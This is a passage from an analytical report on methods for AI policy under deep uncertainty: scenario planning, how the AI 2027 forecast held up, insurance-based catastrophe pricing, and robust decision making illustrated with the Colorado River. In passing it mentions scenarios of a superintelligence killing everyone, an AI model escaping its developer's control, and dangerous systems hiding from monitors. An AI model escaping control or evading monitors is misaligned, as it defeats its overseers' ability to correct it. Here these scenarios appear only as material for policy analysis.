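*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, relied more on discussion. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into five stories with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI stops improving much, and the story ends with either useful,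 widely shared tools or a wave of automated hacking.

CFG concluded that there is no business-as-usual future, and that AI may concentrate power in a few companies, which would particularly threaten the European Union. A minister who read only the OECD's scenarios might plan more for a stall in AI progress.

Discarding combinations greatly affects which futures readers see. Ruling out one pairing of two yes-or-no answers removes a quarter of the list, or 128 of the 512 futures. CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority in that case. One could easily disagree, since governments have raced for smaller stakes. CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it judged misuse more relevant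 to policy and wanted to limit the number of stories, not because it thought these futures unlikely. A reader who did not study the methodology could conclude that open release always leads to large-scale misuse.

### *AI 2027* and what happened next

The most widely read AI scenario, *AI 2027*, presents a best guess at a single future rather than a grid of alternatives. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, drawing on trends, wargames and expert comments. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which a negotiated slowdown leads to a carefully managed future and another in which an uncontrolled race produces a superintelligence that kills everyone. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts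 storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo's prediction of AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

Because the story gives dates and numbers, people can check it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine. In April 2026 an independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the rest as only emerging or not yet testable.

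The gap then narrowed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. In December, MIT Technology Review found the predictions about coding, hacking and power use largely correct, and those about society much less accurate. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) mentions that the stock market had not risen by 30% and that no anti-AI protest had brought 10,000 people to Washington. Kokotajlo told MIT Technology Review that core capabilities were ahead of schedule. In CFG's "Plateau" story, by contrast, progress flattened by late 2026.

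The forecasters moved their dates both later and earlier. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers slipped to 2029 during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, citing faster progress in coding. By August it was November 2027, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

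This is a good record for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, and it is better than that of most forecasts from the same period, which Todd found too slow. But the record covers the story's early chapters. Events up to December 2026 fit both of its endings, so they are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people or whether governments would agree to slow down. The story's poor record on social effects also matters, since the slowdown ending depends on how people and governments respond.

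### Asking what happens next

A single story can still help test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At every step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether each government and company is acting as its incentives suggest.

The group found a problem in its own plans by writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI can outperform the best programmers. It realized that neither side could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash program to develop that technology, and this changed what it thought governments should do first.

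The AI Futures Project also considered a law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using a system it does not trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The law might still help a great deal in a scenario where criminals misuse AI, and the AI Futures Project accepts that a policy may solve only part of the problem. Testing a policy against a scenario is more useful for exposing gaps in the policy than for rejecting it.

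The same questions would be hard to answer for the regulator's staged release. When the monitors raise an alarm, somebody has to order a halt, but by then companies and their customers will depend on the technology and will say the alarm is false. If the regulator cannot write a believable account in which a minister overrules their objections, she should doubt the figure of −60.

One reader objected that leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows incentives may be less realistic than it looks. The AI Futures Project itself warns that writers can become attached to their own story, and that even their best guess may be unlikely to come true. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

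### Why detailed stories seem likely

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A story with twenty such steps has a probability of about 1%.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't make it more likely. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

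Professional forecasters also sometimes judge a detailed scenario more probable than one of its parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, although both events together cannot be more probable than the break alone.

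The effect depends on how one asks the question. In another of their experiments, about 65% of people made the mistake when estimating percentages, but only about 25% did when estimating how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A planner can therefore ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many the story comes true.

Leaving a possibility out of a set of scenarios also affects judgment. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to that branch. People who saw a version with several major causes removed should have attributed about 47% to it, but they attributed only 14%. A set of AI scenarios that omits catastrophe will probably lead readers to underestimate its likelihood in a similar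 way, even if the introduction warns that other futures are possible.

Including a catastrophe may push readers the other way. In a study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, some homeowners heard about the advantages of cable television while others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. The effect may be smaller for extinction, which is harder to imagine than watching television. But a set of scenarios can't be neutral on this point, because the choice of axes influences how dangerous the technology seems. If the regulator had chosen the speed of adoption and the price of computer chips as her axes, for example, she might have written four scenarios without a catastrophe.

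Few controlled experiments test scenario planning. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf had 252 graduate students work on a business problem, and found that those who used scenario planning were less swayed by how the problem was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals judging long-term investments in transport. After working with a scenario, the professionals tended to rate investments higher if they would be useful in it and lower if they would not. Using several scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, though it moved them toward more flexible investments. Neither study could measure whether the decisions turned out better, which would have taken decades.

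### Whether to give the stories probabilities

Planners in the Shell tradition avoid assigning probabilities to scenarios because managers who know which one is most likely tend to plan for it and ignore the others. Climate scientists argued publicly about this practice after the UN's climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to say how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then supply their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, and that probabilities for such choices would be only guesses.

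In the regulator's example, it is difficult to do without them. Suppose *p* is 20%. Staged release is then worth 44 if progress is slow and −64 if it is fast. The moratorium is worth 0 with cooperation and −100 with rivalry. Immediate release is worth −120 in every story. If *f* is the probability of fast progress and *r* the probability of rivalry, staged release beats the moratorium when:

44 − 108f > −100r

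If fast progress is 50% likely, staged release is better as long as rivalry is more than 10% likely. If fast progress is 90% likely, that threshold rises to about 53%. A regulator who will not estimate either probability can still look for repairs that help in every scenario. But if she can fund only one of better monitors and treaty negotiations, she has to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

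Part of the dispute comes from confusing a story with the corner of the grid it illustrates. A detailed story will almost certainly not come true as written, so its own probability is useless for planning. But a corner such as "fast progress with rivalry" covers many possible futures, and planners can sensibly ask how likely they are as a group. They often make such estimates without admitting it. CFG, for example, does not offer its stories as predictions, yet one of its main conclusions is that a future without disruption is unlikely.

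### Asking insurers to price a catastrophe

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that different people write scenarios and judge them. An agency would write a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the losses. The agency would combine and publish the estimates, then repeat the process with a new scenario. This is partly meant to discover dangers. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those known only to God, and each new scenario moves something out of the last group.

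In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of catastrophes per year times the average loss from each. A catastrophe that costs $240 billion and happens once in 500 years has an expected cost of $480 million a year. If underwriters cannot tell whether it happens once in 50 years or once in 5,000, the expected cost could be anywhere from $48 million to $4.8 billion a year.

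The American government already uses scenarios to estimate losses from terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set up a program to share very large terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, describe the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the program have to take part, and at least 90% respond. In one case, involving nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, and Carpenter and colleagues want a version of it for AI.

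In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. This is a more modest request than the one in *Dark Speculation*, and probably a more realistic one. A better loss estimate alone would help the regulator, because the larger the loss, the smaller the probability of hazard needed to rule out immediate release. But insurers count only what they would have to pay. Their figures would omit most of the harm from a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, and all of the harm from extinction, since there would be no claims to pay.

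Probabilities would be harder to get. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that all insurance pricing requires records of how often losses occur and how large they are, and that insurers lack these records for AI. Having money at stake should make underwriters careful, but an answer on a government form would not oblige them to sell insurance at the price it implies. They would also read a vivid story before judging how likely it is, as the forecasters did in 1982. The agency could reduce the story's influence by asking for the probability of any attack that disables a large cloud provider before showing them the scenario about the plane over Virginia.

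AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors stake money on the estimates through *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers earn interest but can lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. AI developers would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on how safe their practices were. To trust that the surcharge matched the danger, investors would need much the same missing data.

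Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could trigger other catastrophes, which would make it far harder to price than a car bomb. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, whatever its cause, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Companies seeking cover now have less reason for optimism. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, disclosed that insurers might not have the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI.

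## Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* (RDM) is a method for finding a *robust policy*, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is best in none. Analysts use a computer model to test a policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the policy. This can show how fast progress has to be before the policy fails, whereas a handful of written scenarios can show only that it fails when progress is fast.

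### Testing the policy first

RDM grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict what would happen. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction, and the skeptics asked what use such insight was. RDM's developers later answered that a model too crude to predict a battle might still help a navy decide which ships to send, if it showed which choices went badly under many assumptions.

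In robust decision making (RDM), the analyst starts with a proposed policy and looks for the conditions under which it would fail. A conventional analyst first tries to get agreement on how likely each future is, and then calculates the best policy. Ministers who will never agree on the probability of a hazard may still agree that a plan has a particular weakness and that fixing it is worth the money.

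The procedure has five steps:

1. The people involved in the decision list the uncertainties they cannot control, the policy levers they can pull, the relationships that connect the two (usually a computer model), and the measures by which they will judge success.
2. Analysts run each policy through the model in a large number of futures, each with different values for the uncertainties.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails. This is called *scenario discovery*, because the scenarios come out of the analysis instead of going into it.
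4. They compare what the policies give up, such as cost against reliability.
5. Everyone uses the results to propose better policies and harsher tests, and the process starts again.

In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of robust decision making to ask whether governments should subsidize low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly companies learn from one another about new equipment. They kept 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record of 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions by the middle of this century differed by as much as a factor of ten. A tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise the tax and subsidy together did best, and where the combination came second it was only slightly worse. They then had a computer search for futures that would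 overturn this conclusion, and it found none despite running for most of the time they spent writing the paper.

### The regulator's policies in 100 futures

A first test of the regulator's three policies might vary only *p*, the probability that the technology is hazardous. The *expected regret* of a policy is how far its expected value falls short of the best policy's at the same *p*. Staged release looks robust because its largest expected regret for *p* between 0 and 50% is 30, compared with 100 for the moratorium and 455 for immediate release.

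But this test varies only *p* and holds fixed the loss of 60 that society suffers if a staged release turns out to be hazardous. If that loss is above 100, minimax regret over the two states (choosing the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest) selects the moratorium. If the loss is above 700, staged release is not best at any probability, as the decision tree showed; immediate release is best when *p* is below 9.1%, and the moratorium is best when *p* is above that. The case for staged release therefore depends on the monitors containing the hazard.

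A better test varies both *p* and the loss under staged release. Suppose *p* takes five values from 5% to 45% and the loss takes ten values from 50 to 950, which makes 50 futures. If the regulator accepts a policy only when its expected regret is at most 50, staged release fails in 24 of them.

To describe those 24 failures simply, analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box containing every future and trims it:

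1. Consider cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, such as the futures with the lowest *p* or those with the highest loss.
2. Make the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box.
3. Repeat until the box is too small to be useful or contains only failures.
4. Look back over the sequence of boxes and choose one.

The choice in the last step involves a trade-off. A box's *density* is the share of its futures that are failures, and its *coverage* is the share of all failures that it contains. Trimming tends to raise density and lower coverage.

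| Slice removed | Futures left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50 | 24 | 48% | 100% |
| *p* = 5% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 100% |
| *p* = 15% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 88% |
| Loss = 50 | 27 | 21 | 78% | 88% |
| Loss = 150 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 88% |
| Loss = 250 | 21 | 20 | 95% | 83% |

The last box contains the futures in which *p* is at least 25% and the loss is at least 350. One more cut would raise the density to 100%, but the box would then miss a quarter of the failures. The method is called patient because, in a real study with thousands of futures and dozens of uncertainties, each cut removes a much thinner slice, so a single bad cut does little harm.

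The regulator should test her other policies as rigorously. Suppose she adds 50 more futures, identical to the first except that a rival country releases the technology whatever she does. A hazardous technology would then cause a loss of 500 units at home even under a moratorium.

| Policy | Acceptable if the moratorium holds (of 50) | Acceptable if a rival releases (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
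| Release | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Staged release | 26 | 44 | 70 |
| Moratorium | 46 | 19 | 65 |

The moratorium is easily the most robust policy in the first 50 futures, but staged release is slightly ahead over all 100.

She can now try to fix staged release where it is weakest. An automatic shutdown that limited the loss to 200 would make staged release acceptable in 92 of the 100 futures. In the other eight, *p* is 45% and staged release misses the standard by only 1.5 units. The next round of testing would have to include futures in which the shutdown does not work.

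### Measures of robustness

The shutdown also lowers the moratorium's score, from 65 to 39, although the moratorium has not changed. Regret compares each policy with the best one available, so improving one policy makes the others look worse. An analyst can avoid this by using an absolute standard, such as an expected value of at least zero. The moratorium meets that standard in 50 of the 100 futures, compared with 36 for the original staged release and 20 for immediate release. Which of the original policies is most robust therefore depends on the standard used. Staged release with the shutdown ranks first under both standards, and meets the absolute one in 64 futures.

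Counting the futures in which a policy is acceptable is only one way to measure robustness. Maximin and minimax regret are two others. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, with a weight α on the best:

score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

In the regulator's original table, this rule selects staged release when α is between 46.2% and 96.9%. These limits are equivalent to the decision tree's break-even probabilities, because each policy in the table has only two outcomes and 1 − α weights them in the same way as *p*. A regulator who chooses α is therefore in effect choosing a probability.

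RDM has no official measure of robustness. Its developers treat the choice of measure as part of framing the problem, and they often prefer to count the futures in which a policy performs acceptably, so that one extreme future does not decide the result. This is sensible for many purposes but could be dangerous for catastrophic risks, because a policy that works well in 99 futures and causes extinction in the hundredth would score 99%. Anyone using RDM for such risks would need a separate measure for catastrophe, with a much stricter standard.

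### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed a different way of measuring robustness, called *info-gap decision theory*. The analyst starts from a best estimate and finds the largest distance *h* such that the policy is still acceptable at every value within *h* of the estimate. This distance is the policy's robustness.

Suppose the regulator's best estimate of *p* is 1%, and she requires an expected value of at least 60. Immediate release meets this requirement until *p* reaches 3.6%, and staged release until it reaches 7.7%, so staged release leaves more room for error in her estimate. If she requires 68 instead, immediate release meets the requirement up to 2.9% and staged release only up to 1.5%. Ben-Haim recommends plotting the tolerable error against the required value, so that decision-makers can see how much room for error they lose by demanding more.

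The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method searches only near the estimate. It works outward from there and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't test anything farther away. Yet Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and the true value may be far from it.

The regulator's example illustrates the objection if *p* is 15%, her best estimate of the loss under staged release is 60, and she accepts any policy with an expected regret of at most 50. Staged release is acceptable until the loss reaches 730, so it can tolerate an error of 670 in her estimate. The moratorium has an expected regret of 50.5 at her estimate, so it has no robustness. But if the loss could be anything from 0 to 1,000, the moratorium is acceptable over about 94% of that range and staged release over only 73%. Info-gap theory ranks staged release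 far ahead because the moratorium exceeds the regret limit by 0.5 at her best estimate.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is just maximin applied to a neighborhood of the estimate. Ben-Haim replies that maximin needs a known worst case, while info-gap theory sets no limit on how large the error might be. His reply seems a fair description of how people use the two methods, but it does not answer the first objection.

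The objection matters less when the starting estimate rests on good evidence. If the figure of 60 came from trials of the monitoring system, values near 60 would deserve more attention than values near 900, and it would be reasonable to search outward from 60. But experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by AI differ so widely that an analyst who starts from one of them has already favored some experts over others. She could repeat the analysis from several starting points, though with enough of them she would be doing something close to RDM.

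### The Colorado River

The largest public application of these methods concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement and a 1944 treaty together allocated 16.5 million acre-feet a year to the states and Mexico (an acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep), but the river's natural flow averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year from 2016 to 2025.

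The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams, first used RDM in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. It simulated the river month by month to 2060 in 23,508 futures, which combined different river flows, demands for water and operating rules. Scenario discovery identified two conditions that together put supplies in the lower part of the river at risk: a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Evan Bloom later found that if the most severe decline in supply had a probability of about 30%, probably none of the measures under consideration would be enough.

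The current operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation built its analysis of their replacement around these methods. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) explains why. The Bureau had funded research into better flow forecasts since 2004, with limited success. Its earlier planning relied on risk percentages, which did not convey the real danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought.

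An appendix to the draft, the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), explains why such percentages can mislead. (DMDU, or decision making under deep uncertainty, is the family of methods that includes RDM.) The risk percentage is the share of simulations in which a reservoir falls too low, so it depends on which river flows the analyst simulates. It will be falsely reassuring if the next decades are drier than those flows, and will lead to needless cuts if they are wetter.

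The Bureau tested its options in 400 possible futures for the river. The options differ mainly in how much water they hold back in the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and how deeply they cut deliveries to users downstream. The table gives the share of futures in which each reservoir stays above a critical level in every month from 2027 to 2039. For Lake Powell that level is 3,500 feet above sea level, just above the lowest level at which its dam can generate electricity. The last column gives an average flow for 2027 to 2036. If the actual average is at or below that figure, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once. Cuts and flows are in millions of acre-feet a year.

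| Option | Largest planned cut | Lake Powell stays high enough | Lake Mead stays high enough | Lake Powell fails at a flow of |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply driven, cuts by seniority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply driven, cuts shared in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
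| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |
| Preferred option, as modeled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |

The Bureau used a simplified form of PRIM to find the thresholds. It looked at one measure of river flow at a time, such as the driest year or the driest ten years, because rules that combine several measures are harder to explain. According to the appendix, it set each threshold so that about 90% of the futures on the safe side really were safe.

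The thresholds are easier to use than the percentages because a water manager can compare them with recent conditions without knowing the probability of any future. The supply-driven options would fail at a ten-year average of 12.5 million acre-feet, and the last ten years were drier than that, so these options would probably fail if the coming decade resembles the last one.

The Bureau of Reclamation's preferred option ranks third in robustness for Lake Powell and fourth for Lake Mead. The Bureau argues that it strikes a better balance, because users would lose less water on average than under similarly protective options. That is a judgment about how much water farms and cities should give up to protect the reservoirs. Analysts can use RDM to estimate how much protection each cut provides, but not to settle that judgment.

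### Whether RDM improves decisions

There is good evidence that the method changed which options the government considered. The Bureau of Reclamation put a version of its model on a public website, where anyone could design a policy for the river and test it in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 policies. The Bureau credits the site with a major role in shaping the maximum-flexibility option, which began as a proposal from conservation groups and turned out to protect Lake Powell best. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of such groups welcomed the method because it did not assume the river would soon recover.

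RDM is also supposed to help opponents agree, but its results there are worse. After four years of meetings, webinars and shared modeling, the seven states had not reached a long-term agreement. On August 21, 2026, the government went ahead without one and adopted a ten-year framework, under which it expects to issue new operating rules about every two years (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The states might have been even further apart without the analysis, but nobody can check. They also disagree about who should give up water, and understanding the risks better does not resolve that disagreement.

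It is harder still to establish whether the new rules are better than those a conventional analysis would have produced. Even ten years of experience will cover only one sequence of wet and dry years, and a wet decade would make almost any policy look good. Researchers have run some laboratory and field tests of RDM's charts and procedures, but its developers accept that it needs much more evaluation. The Bureau's complaint about its old risk percentages is probably the strongest practical argument for the change, but it shows only that the earlier approach failed on this river, not that RDM succeeds.

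### Using RDM for AI

Advanced AI seems well suited to RDM because experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Lempert, who helped develop the method, recommends it for periods of rapid change in general. He thinks using several models and involving the public in the analysis could repair relations between experts and the people they advise.

Some writers on AI policy have taken up the idea. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens if prevention fails. The policies commit each company to act when its own models become dangerous enough, but they contain no plan for problems that involve several organizations. One example is a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

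Mengesha cites RDM as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts and proposes a *scenario response registry*. A public authority would write a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of power grids and similar systems would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. People who disagree about how likely a crisis is could still file such plans, which is the main thing the proposal takes from RDM. However, people would test the plans by reading them against the crises in the library, which is closer to scenario planning and would not find combinations of conditions that the authority had overlooked.

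*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for government agencies that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It includes monitoring what AI systems can do, sorting uses by risk, and reviewing the rules every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the article does not test the framework empirically, so its usability in all three futures is still a design goal. Before calling the framework robust, an RDM analyst would want to test it in a few hundred simulated futures to find where it fails.

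It is unclear whether anyone has completed a full RDM analysis of an AI policy with a working simulation model. The main obstacle is building the model. Hydrologists argue about future rainfall, but they agree on how water moves through a reservoir. Robalino and Lempert could discard any version of their economic model that failed to reproduce fifty years of history. There is no such history for a loss of control over AI, so an analyst has little reason to discard any version. One model might assume that monitors usually catch a dangerous system and another that such systems usually hide from them, and running each model thousands of times would not help anyone choose between them.

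RDM should work better for narrower questions about AI, such as how large a team an agency needs to handle AI-assisted fraud. Agencies can count fraud cases, although Xavier notes that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain limited. For the larger questions, a very simple model may still be useful if nobody mistakes it for a forecast. The 100 futures in the regulator's example fit in a spreadsheet and were enough to show that staged release depends on containing the hazard and that a moratorium depends on other countries.

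### The ranges, the model and the standard

An RDM analyst does not have to state the probability of a catastrophe, but her other baseline assumptions can matter just as much.

The analyst has to choose which futures to include and how many of each kind. In the regulator's example, staged release is acceptable in 52% of the futures where the moratorium holds and 88% of those where a rival releases the technology. The moratorium is acceptable in 92% of the first group and 38% of the second. Staged release comes out ahead only if the rival releases the technology in more than about 44% of the futures. The example used 50% for convenience. Anyone who ranks policies by counting futures gives each future equal weight, which works much like a probability even if the analyst declines to assign probabilities.

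Some experts made the same kind of criticism on the Colorado. They thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. Adding drier futures would lower the percentages in the table. It should have much less effect on the thresholds, because a policy that fails at a flow of 10.1 million acre-feet will fail at that flow no matter how many dry futures the analyst includes. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the conditions for failure than to the scores.

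The thresholds still depend on the model. The Colorado River District's *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026) objected that several options in the draft relied on upstream users saving up to 500,000 acre-feet of water a year. The model treated this water as available to stabilize the reservoirs, although the government had not analyzed the effects of saving it. If the water is not saved, these options will fail at higher flows than the thresholds suggest. More runs would not reveal this, because every run contains the same assumption.

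The standard of acceptable performance is also a choice. If a regulator accepts an expected regret of 100 instead of 50, staged release without the shutdown fails in 17 of the first 50 futures instead of 24. The Bureau required Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. A looser standard would have raised the scores, perhaps by more for some options than for others.

RDM's defenders accept all this, but reply that every method depends on such choices and that RDM makes them visible, so people can dispute them. A critic who thinks a range is too narrow can widen it and run the model again. The Bureau of Reclamation did something similar in an appendix, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which recalculated the robustness of the options under other assumptions about upstream demand for water. A single probability of catastrophe is much harder to examine in this way because it combines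 dozens of judgments.

The reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that critics have the means to use what they are shown. Building a detailed model can cost more than many governments can afford, and a citizens' group that distrusts the model may be unable to build its own. An agency could also publish thousands of runs and mention the one assumption that matters only in a technical appendix.

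Even when every assumption is explicit, someone has to decide whether a policy's weak point is worth worrying about. The Bureau of Reclamation's preferred option would probably fail to protect Lake Powell if flows averaged 10.1 million acre-feet or less over ten years. The Bureau considers this "reasonably unlikely" because the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. This is a rough judgment of probability, which the analysis was meant to avoid, and it assumes that past flows are a fair guide to future ones. In the same document, the Bureau estimates that the ten years ending in 2026 will set a new record low of about 11.5 million.

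## Waiting, learning and keeping options open

An analyst who tests policies in thousands of possible futures usually assumes that the regulator must choose a policy before learning which future will occur. Sometimes the regulator can wait and learn part of this first, but waiting has drawbacks, and someone else may act in the meantime.

### The cost of giving up a choice

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land when people will know more about its value next year. Building is irreversible, but people who wait can still build next year. An analyst who compares building now with preserving the land forever omits the choice of waiting a year and then deciding. Building now removes that choice, so Arrow and Fisher concluded that the analyst should subtract its value from the expected benefits of building. This applies even to people who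 do not mind risk. The extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open while information arrives is its *option value*.

At a 5% probability of hazard, full release of the regulator's hypothetical technology has an expected value of 45, while a permanent moratorium is worth zero. A moratorium that she can lift if a conclusive study finds the technology safe is worth 95 minus the loss from delay. If the delay reduces the value by 10, waiting is worth 85, compared with 63.5 for starting a staged release now. If she waited and learned nothing, she would end up with a late staged release worth 53.5. The option value is the difference between 85 and 53.5, which is 31.5 and equals the value of perfect information in her decision tree.

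Now suppose a rival country may release the technology to everyone before the study is finished. That outcome is worth 45 on average, and she still pays 10 for the delay. If *q* is the chance that the rival goes first, waiting beats staged release when:

95(1 − q) + 45q − 10 > 63.5

This holds only while *q* is below 43%. That limit applies if a staged release at home would keep the rival from going ahead, perhaps because the rival would wait to see what the monitors found. If the rival is just as likely to release the technology either way, staged release loses value too, and the limit rises to 68%.

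Waiting for a study is less valuable if the study can make mistakes. With the test from the decision tree, which misses a fifth of hazards, waiting is worth 69.75 when there is no rival. It beats immediate staged release only if *q* is below 18%, compared with 43% for a study that makes no mistakes.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Delay also causes irreversible losses, although Arrow and Fisher's argument seems to favor caution. If the technology would have cured a disease, some patients will die during the study. Their deaths count toward the loss from delay, which may be far more than 10, but they do not reduce option value, because the regulator can still release the technology later. A moratorium reduces option value only if it removes a later choice, for instance because the researchers change careers or a temporary law becomes permanent. In the example, if there is no rival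 but the moratorium has more than a 23% chance of becoming permanent, the regulator should start the staged release now.

Researchers disagree about how often temporary restrictions become permanent. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulations are harder to change than people expect. They think excessive rules on nuclear power led to many deaths from air pollution. But courts and officials rolled back American restrictions on encryption software, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

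Economists who study climate policy face the same difficulty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on a power station to meet an emissions limit can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until the limit is clearly necessary. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Extinction is a special case because it removes every later choice, while a legislature can at least try to repeal a ban. This favors waiting if waiting lowers the chance of extinction. Waiting may not lower it if a less careful country would build the same technology during the delay.

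### Collingridge's dilemma

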